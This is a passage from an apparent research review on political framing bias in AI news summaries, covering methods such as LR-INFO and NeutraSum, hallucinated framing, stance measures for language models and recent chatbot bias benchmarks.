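Bang and colleagues also trained LR-INFO in one direction at a time. The arousal score was 2.33 with left-to-right training only and 2.47 with right-to-left only. Both scores are close to that of NeuS-Title and well above the 1.78 of two-way training. This supports the two-way design, although two-way training at a weight of 1.5 scored 2.39, no better than left-to-right training alone.

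Fung and her colleagues argue that one-way training pushes a model toward the opposite side instead of toward neutrality. The arousal score cannot confirm this because it does not distinguish left from right. The examples conflict. For a story from before the 2018 midterm elections, the right-to-left model repeated a left-leaning headline, "The Blue Wave Is Real, and It's a Monster", which fits the explanation. But for the church visit, the same model wrote "Trump Pays Homage to Church Burned in Riots", which comes almost word for word from the right-leaning headline and does not fit.

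### What human raters and the outputs add

For each of 30 events, Bang and colleagues asked three people whether the LR-INFO or the NeuS-Title summary was more biased. The raters were politically moderate and had no ties to the United States. By majority vote, LR-INFO was less biased in about 16 cases and NeuS-Title in about 7, and the other 7 were draws. Agreement between raters was moderate (Cohen's kappa 0.427).

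The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.019 but does not state how the test treated draws. The figure matches the probability of at least 16 wins in 30 if a win, a draw and a loss were equally likely. Without the draws, LR-INFO won 16 of 23, and a standard two-sided test gives a *p*-value of about 0.09. This still favors LR-INFO, but it is weaker evidence than a *p*-value of 0.019 would be. The raters judged only bias, so a summary could win by leaving out information.

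One pair of summaries from this test illustrates the problem. In both, Trump was to address the Conservative Political Action Conference in his first speech since leaving office. NeuS-Title added that he was expected to attack President Biden's immigration policies. Bang and colleagues count this sentence as bias-inducing and credit LR-INFO with removing it. "Attack" is a charged word, but the expected subject of a speech is ordinary news, and a neutral editor could have kept the sentence with a milder verb.

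Most of the other outputs in the paper are as short as headlines and may be the titles that the model writes before its summaries. Some are good. LR-INFO extracted the central fact, "Mueller Indicts 13 Russians," from three analytical pieces on the Russia investigation whose headlines were about what the latest charges meant. The method seems to work best when, as here, the outlets agree on what happened but differ over its significance.

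LR-INFO works less well when the main news is a disagreement. In the midterm example, the left-leaning outlet predicted a Democratic wave, the right-leaning one warned Democrats not to get excited, and the center outlet reported a Democratic advantage in the Midwest. LR-INFO generated the title "Midterm elections in the U.S. Election," which has no slant but gives almost no information. AllSides asked in its title whether there would be a blue wave, which at least told readers what the dispute was about.

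A summary limited to common ground can also leave out a correction. When Trump resumed campaigning after his COVID-19 infection, the left-leaning headline noted that he had falsely claimed the virus was disappearing. LR-INFO's version was "Trump Holds First Public Event Since Contracting COVID-19." AllSides' title also leaves out the false claim, so the omission was consistent with the model's training. If only one outlet points out a falsehood, a method that looks for shared content will tend to treat the correction as that outlet's slant.

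Bang and colleagues present LR-INFO's headline for the church visit, "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests", as a success because it replaced "riots" with "protests". This moved the wording to the center, but the selection of facts stayed on the right, even though LR-INFO was the variant meant to address informational bias. It dropped the action against protesters, which the left-leaning headline, the center headline and AllSides' title had all mentioned, and kept the burning of the church, which only the right-leaning headline had mentioned.

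### NeutraSum's alternative

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to both of the Hong Kong group's methods in *NeutraSum*. They argue that neutralizing a title does not address bias in the summary itself, and that a model cannot strictly map one article onto another because articles on the same event often contain different facts. The second objection is correct about the task but does not refute the method. Bang and colleagues could reply that the mapping is supposed to fail where the articles differ, and that only the shared facts are worth learning. The objection is stronger as a warning that the model may learn to invent facts, since the loss penalizes it for not producing facts it was never given.

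NeutraSum keeps the ordinary summarization loss and adds two others, each with a weight of one third. Both work on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and use a second collection of left-leaning and right-leaning articles that need not cover the same event.

The equal-distance loss is the absolute difference between two similarities:

L_ED = | sim(*h*, *h*_left) − sim(*h*, *h*_right) |

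Here *h* is the model's embedding of the three source articles, and the other two are average embeddings of partisan articles from the second collection. The loss is zero when *h* is equally similar to both sides. The contrastive loss pulls *h* toward the embedding of the AllSides summary and pushes it away from the partisan articles.

This avoids training the model to write partisan text, but similarity between embeddings depends on subject as well as politics, so an article about taxes may be closer to the left-leaning sample just because that sample discusses taxes. The equal-distance loss also treats neutrality as a midpoint, but AllSides' own summaries often aren't midpoints. Neither of the new losses directly measures the summary the model writes, because *h* represents what the model has read.

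Luo and colleagues first evaluated the model with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire about political views. In a revised version from October 2025, retitled *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints*, they acknowledge that the test measures a model's general disposition, not the bias in a given summary. They therefore added a second metric. A language model, Llama 3.1, identifies the words in a summary that express an attitude toward its main subject, and the VAD lexicon provides ratings for those words.

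On this metric's arousal component, NeutraSum scores 1.72, NeuS-Title 1.81 and the AllSides summaries 1.48. The gain is small, and the metric is questionable because it rates Pegasus-Multi, at 1.75, better than NeuS-Title, although Pegasus-Multi scored about three times as high as NeuS-Title on the original measure. Luo and colleagues did not include the 2023 loss among their baselines, so they did not test their main objection to it.

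The paper's two sample summaries also raise doubts. In 2021 Biden canceled a trip to Chicago during negotiations over his spending bills. NeutraSum connected the cancellation to a dispute over government funding and the debt ceiling, apparently by combining the event in the right-leaning article with background from the center article. The wording is calm, but the explanation for the cancellation differs from the one AllSides gave.

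The other summary is about the Texas abortion law. NeutraSum took most of it from the right-leaning article, including the term "heartbeat abortion law", and added a sentence on each side's views. According to the addition, opponents of the law think it "does not go far enough". Luo and colleagues present this as a neutral account of both positions, but AllSides had reported that left and center outlets often described the law as too restrictive.

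## Political slant that language models add themselves

### Invented content in neutral summaries

Lee and colleagues found politically charged material in their test systems' outputs that was in none of the source articles, although they had initially assumed that slant comes from the articles. This is hallucinated framing bias, since researchers use "hallucination" to mean content that a language model invents.

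The main example is Trump's reaction to a BuzzFeed report. According to the source, Trump "blasted" the report on a Saturday and called it "phony". One of the two systems trained on groups of news stories moved the event to Sunday and described BuzzFeed as a "dishonest" and "fake news" outlet. It also made up a quotation in which Trump complained that the media wanted the president to look as if he had something to hide. A reader would have no reason to doubt that Trump wrote it. Trump's critics might see a loss of temper and his supporters a fair complaint, so it is hard to tell which side this favors.

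Other fabrications are easier to spot. One summary about Marie Yovanovitch, the former US ambassador to Ukraine, falsely described Paul Ryan as a Trump lawyer who had spent more than a year trying to get rid of her, and George W. Bush as his chief of staff. It attributed this to the Wall Street Journal, which could mislead even readers who look for attributions. Lee and colleagues suspect that such material comes from text the models memorized during training.

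To measure how much the systems invented, they used an automatic score called FeQA, which Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, had developed for summaries of single articles. It works in four steps:

1. Pick out the names and other noun phrases in a summary sentence.
2. Have a language model write a question to which each phrase is the answer.
3. Have a second model answer the same question from the source text.
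4. Compare the two answers word by word. The average overlap is the score.

A higher score means that questions tend to have the same answers in the summary and its source. The two systems trained on groups of news stories, BART-Multi and Pegasus-Multi, scored far lower than the others, at 21.06 and 22.24 percent. NeuS-FT scored 58.50, BART-CNN 58.03, LexRank 53.44 and NeuS-Title 45.95.

LexRank only copies sentences, so it cannot invent anything, yet it scored just 53.44. A score in the fifties therefore seems close to the best possible here, and the missing points mostly reflect errors in the measurement. Durmus and colleagues found that their score correlated with human judgments of faithfulness at 0.32 on one news dataset and 0.26 on another, which was modest but better than any other measure they tried. The model that answers the questions also made more mistakes when the article was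 long, and a neutral summary has three source articles.

NeuS-Title scores about 12 points lower than NeuS-FT, although its wording is calmer. Lee and colleagues illustrate its neutral framing with a summary that contains an error of the kind FeQA should detect. The summary attributes the 81 document requests to the House Select Committee on Intelligence, while the left-leaning source article names the House Judiciary Committee. If the second model answered "House Judiciary Committee", the two names would share two words, and the standard overlap formula (F1) would give 0.5. "President Trump" and "Donald Trump" also get 0.5, so the score can penalize a harmless variation as much as a factual error.

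Some of NeuS-Title's lower score may therefore come from rephrasing, but probably not all of it. Lei and Huang's raters found invented material in more than a quarter of its summaries. Durmus and colleagues found that real errors become more common as models copy less. Human judges rated one summarizer's sentences about 95 percent faithful when it was trained on a dataset that rewards near-copying, but about 61 percent faithful when it was trained on one that requires paraphrase.

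This result is awkward for neutral summarization because removing slanted wording requires rewriting, which gives a model more opportunities to make errors. The sentence NeuS-FT copied about the waste of taxpayers' money was faithful to its source but kept all of the slant.

The claim that invented content causes high bias scores has less support. The two systems with the lowest FeQA scores have the highest arousal scores, but this may be partly because of the length of their summaries. NeuS-Title does not fit the pattern, since it is less faithful than NeuS-FT but has the lowest arousal score. Naming the wrong committee is also not a partisan error. Lee and colleagues inferred the link from reading examples and did not test it experimentally, for instance by deleting the invented sentences and scoring the summaries again.

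The arousal score in Fung's research could be adapted to measure slant that a language model adds itself. If the score ignored words from the source articles instead of words from the neutral AllSides summary, it would count only charged words that the model had introduced. This version would not need a neutral summary, but it would still count a harmless synonym as an addition.

### Measuring slant without a source article

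When a model writes about politics without an article to summarize, any slant in the text cannot come from a source article. Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, studied this situation in eleven open models, including versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, the Chinese-English model Yi and the Arabic-English model Jais. Each model wrote 1,000 news headlines on each of 14 topics. Ten topics were policy issues such as immigration and the death penalty, and four were events or disputes such as the war in Ukraine.

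The researchers began with stance, meaning the side a model takes on an issue. They had each model write two more sets of headlines, one for and one against. For same-sex marriage, one "pro" headline was "Same-Sex Couples Finally Have the Freedom to Marry", and one "anti" headline was "Same-Sex Marriage Threatens Traditional Family Values". They then converted all headlines to embeddings and matched each ordinary headline with the most similar one in each set:

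stance strength = | average similarity to the nearest "pro" headline − average similarity to the nearest "anti" headline |

The larger average determines the side. If the difference is not statistically significant (at *p* = 0.01), the model counts as neutral on that issue. Bang and colleagues applied this method only to the ten policy issues, because the four events do not divide clearly into two sides.

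Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and issue were neutral. The models mostly leaned liberal on gun control, same-sex marriage, public education and healthcare reform, but the larger LLaMA-2 model, with 13 billion parameters, opposed immigration with a strength of 14 percentage points. On reproductive rights, five models were in favor, five against and one neutral. This split contradicts the paper's introduction, which gives reproductive rights as an example of an issue on which the models are more liberal.

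Few results were neutral, but with 1,000 headlines per issue, even a tiny difference in similarity can be statistically significant. The strength of a stance is more informative, and it varied widely. On same-sex marriage, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 scored 23, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 3.3.

Bang and colleagues analyzed framing by separating content from style, a division similar to the one between informational and lexical framing bias. To measure content, they used GPT-3.5 to sort the headlines into 15 general frames, such as economics, morality and public health, and another program to count the people, places and organizations mentioned. To measure style, they used a classifier to determine whether a headline was positive or negative about each one it mentioned.

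Models that took the same side could still emphasize different things. The smaller LLaMA-2 model mentioned the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as average in headlines about same-sex marriage, while the larger Yi model seldom did. Most models wrote mainly about the United States even when the topic did not call for it. On immigration, most models mentioned the US more than any other entity, and nearly all had Trump among their ten most mentioned. The models' style tended to match their stance. Three models that supported same-sex marriage wrote negatively about bans on it and positively about same-sex couples.

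Larger models were not necessarily more neutral. The 6-billion-parameter Yi model was neutral on four of ten issues and had the weakest stances on average. A separate classifier detected biased wording in 1.9 percent of its headlines, compared with 3.8 percent for the 34-billion-parameter version. Falcon's smaller version was also slightly less biased than its larger one. These pairs are too few to show that bias generally increases with model size, and Bang and colleagues do not claim that it does.

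The group's earlier work used AllSides summaries as the reference. By 2024, Bang and colleagues considered it "exceedingly difficult" to define what an unbiased text should contain and how it should sound, so they compared the framing of different models instead. This avoids treating one editor's choices as the standard, but it cannot reveal a slant that every model shares. The researchers found the focus on the United States because they also looked at plain counts.

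Under the stance measure, an unbiased model should still be equally close to both sides. That is a reasonable aim for the death penalty but a poor one for climate change, where the two reference sets represent "advocates" and "deniers". Headlines that accurately report climate research will resemble the first set more and will be scored as biased. Same-sex marriage raises a similar problem. "Taiwan Legalizes Same-Sex Marriage" accurately reports a real event, but it is probably closer to the "pro" headlines because opponents would seldom write about legalization in those terms.

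Another objection is that the reference headlines come from the model under test. Two models could write identical ordinary headlines and get different scores because one wrote milder "anti" headlines than the other. This might explain some of the gap between the two LLaMA-2 models. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that the two reference sets may not be equally extreme. They argue that models contain different information about a topic, and that a model's own headlines reflect that information. This is a fair reason to use them for studying a single model, but a shared set written by people would be more convincing for ranking models.

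Bang and colleagues also did not check whether the headlines were true or how invented events affected the scores, although the 2022 paper had raised this problem.

### Later tests of news summaries

In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined how often models frame a story, in any direction, when they summarize it. They collected 15,499 summaries of BBC articles from 27 systems. A summary counted as framed if it presented events through a recognizable interpretation. For example, a BBC writer reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while a model wrote that a "growing scandal" had hit the country.

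Three OpenAI models labeled every summary by majority vote, and experts checked a sample of 320. The experts agreed with 77.8 percent of the "framed" labels but found framing in 16.3 percent of the summaries labeled "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi corrected for these errors by counting each "framed" label as 0.778 and each "not framed" label as 0.163. If the models labeled half of a system's summaries as framed, its corrected framing rate would be about 47 percent.

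Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed news more than the BBC's writers did. In political news, the writers' framing rate was about 53 percent, and nearly all of the most capable models exceeded it. Models fine-tuned on BBC summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions. This fits Lei and Huang's comparison, in which models trained on AllSides summaries had lower bias scores than GPT-4.

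The comparison with human writers depends on the correction for labeling errors, which is based only on machine-written summaries. If the labeling models make different errors on human writing, the gap could be larger or smaller than it appears. The effect of model size is also unclear. Small models framed less, partly because their summaries were poor, but within a family of models the larger versions framed slightly less. Pastorino and Moosavi revised the paper in 2026, but the models they tested are old and include GPT-2, GPT-3 and early LLaMA models.

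More recent models seem to drift toward the center. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, summarize 1,000 articles with AllSides labels. Each model wrote a faithful, a centrist, a left-leaning and a right-leaning summary. Google's Gemini 3 Pro labeled between 89 and 97 percent of the centrist summaries as center. Only 38 to 44 percent of the faithful summaries received the same label as the original article, compared with about 33 percent expected from guessing.

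All the models were worse at writing right-leaning summaries than left-leaning ones. Grok 4 did best, with 95 percent of its left-leaning and 83 percent of its right-leaning summaries labeled as intended. For GPT-5, the figures were 89 and 60 percent. Four smaller open models produced recognizably right-leaning summaries at most 17 percent of the time.

Kennedy and colleagues call the general pattern "center-collapse" and suggest that safety training makes models cautious, but they did not test this explanation. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, may be part of the cause. In a separate test on 12,000 full articles, it and the other commercial models chose "center" too often, and even the best model matched the AllSides label only 48 percent of the time. Gemini was also one of the nine models that wrote summaries. A human check of a few hundred summaries would have helped to separate slant in the summaries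 from errors in the judging.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 13 open models on groups of left, center and right articles, the same kind of input the Hong Kong group used. According to their classifier, the summaries gave too little room to centrist views and too much to partisan ones. The two studies used different articles, different classifiers and mostly different models, so comparing them does not show which is right about current systems in general.

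Huang and colleagues also found that medium-sized models had the best overall balance, and that instructions to be fair had mixed effects. In all three model families, these instructions led to summaries that mentioned fewer of the people and organizations in the articles. Prompting for fairness can reduce one kind of imbalance by making summaries leave more out, as the polarity minimization loss sometimes did.

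A smaller comparison suggests that models' summaries lean left. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models for neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from center outlets. The better summaries from all four resembled left-leaning coverage of the same events more than right-leaning coverage. This would be evidence that the models added slant only if the center reports were equally similar to both sides.

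### Tests of current chatbots

Developers now publish their own bias tests, partly because of political pressure. A July 2025 US executive order was meant to keep "woke" AI out of government, but Axios reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) that it was unclear how companies could comply.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias by five behaviors: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing political questions without good reason. One-sided coverage is close to informational framing bias, while the other four mostly concern conversation. OpenAI tested models on about 500 questions, with GPT-5 as the grader, and GPT-5's own bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models. The test excluded web search, where a chatbot is most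 likely to summarize news.

OpenAI also wrote reference answers to guide the grading, although Fung's group had stopped using this kind of reference for framing. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not get a perfect score.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, used GPT-5 to check its automatic grader on 250 prompts. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one looked neutral only because it had not engaged with the request.

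Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, object that OpenAI took its criteria from the behavior of its own models, which makes the test circular. The objection has some force, since a bias that OpenAI's staff did not notice would not become a criterion. For their own test, journalists, policy experts and former officials helped to write the rules, and AI judges applied them to answers to 3,135 questions about politics and current events. The results are from May 2026:

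| Model | Neutral answers | Direction of slanted answers | Answers without a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | left, 4.9 to 1 | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | left, 12.7 to 1 | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | left, 15.5 to 1 | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | right, 4.2 to 1 | 57.1% |

The ratios cover only answers that failed the neutrality test and leaned clearly to one side. Claude was more often neutral than GPT-5.5 but made false claims in far more of its answers. Part of that difference is because Claude made more claims per answer, about 17 compared with 14 for GPT-5.5. The fact-checking judge also rejected some claims that experts accepted.

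The neutrality judge agreed well with the experts (F1 of 0.86). Its rules depend on the question. A model should correct a false premise without overcorrecting, and give both sides when the question is about values. This handles the climate problem better than a measure that always expects equal distance from two camps. But Wilde and colleagues keep the full decision procedure private, so outsiders cannot check how it distinguishes a correction from a slant.
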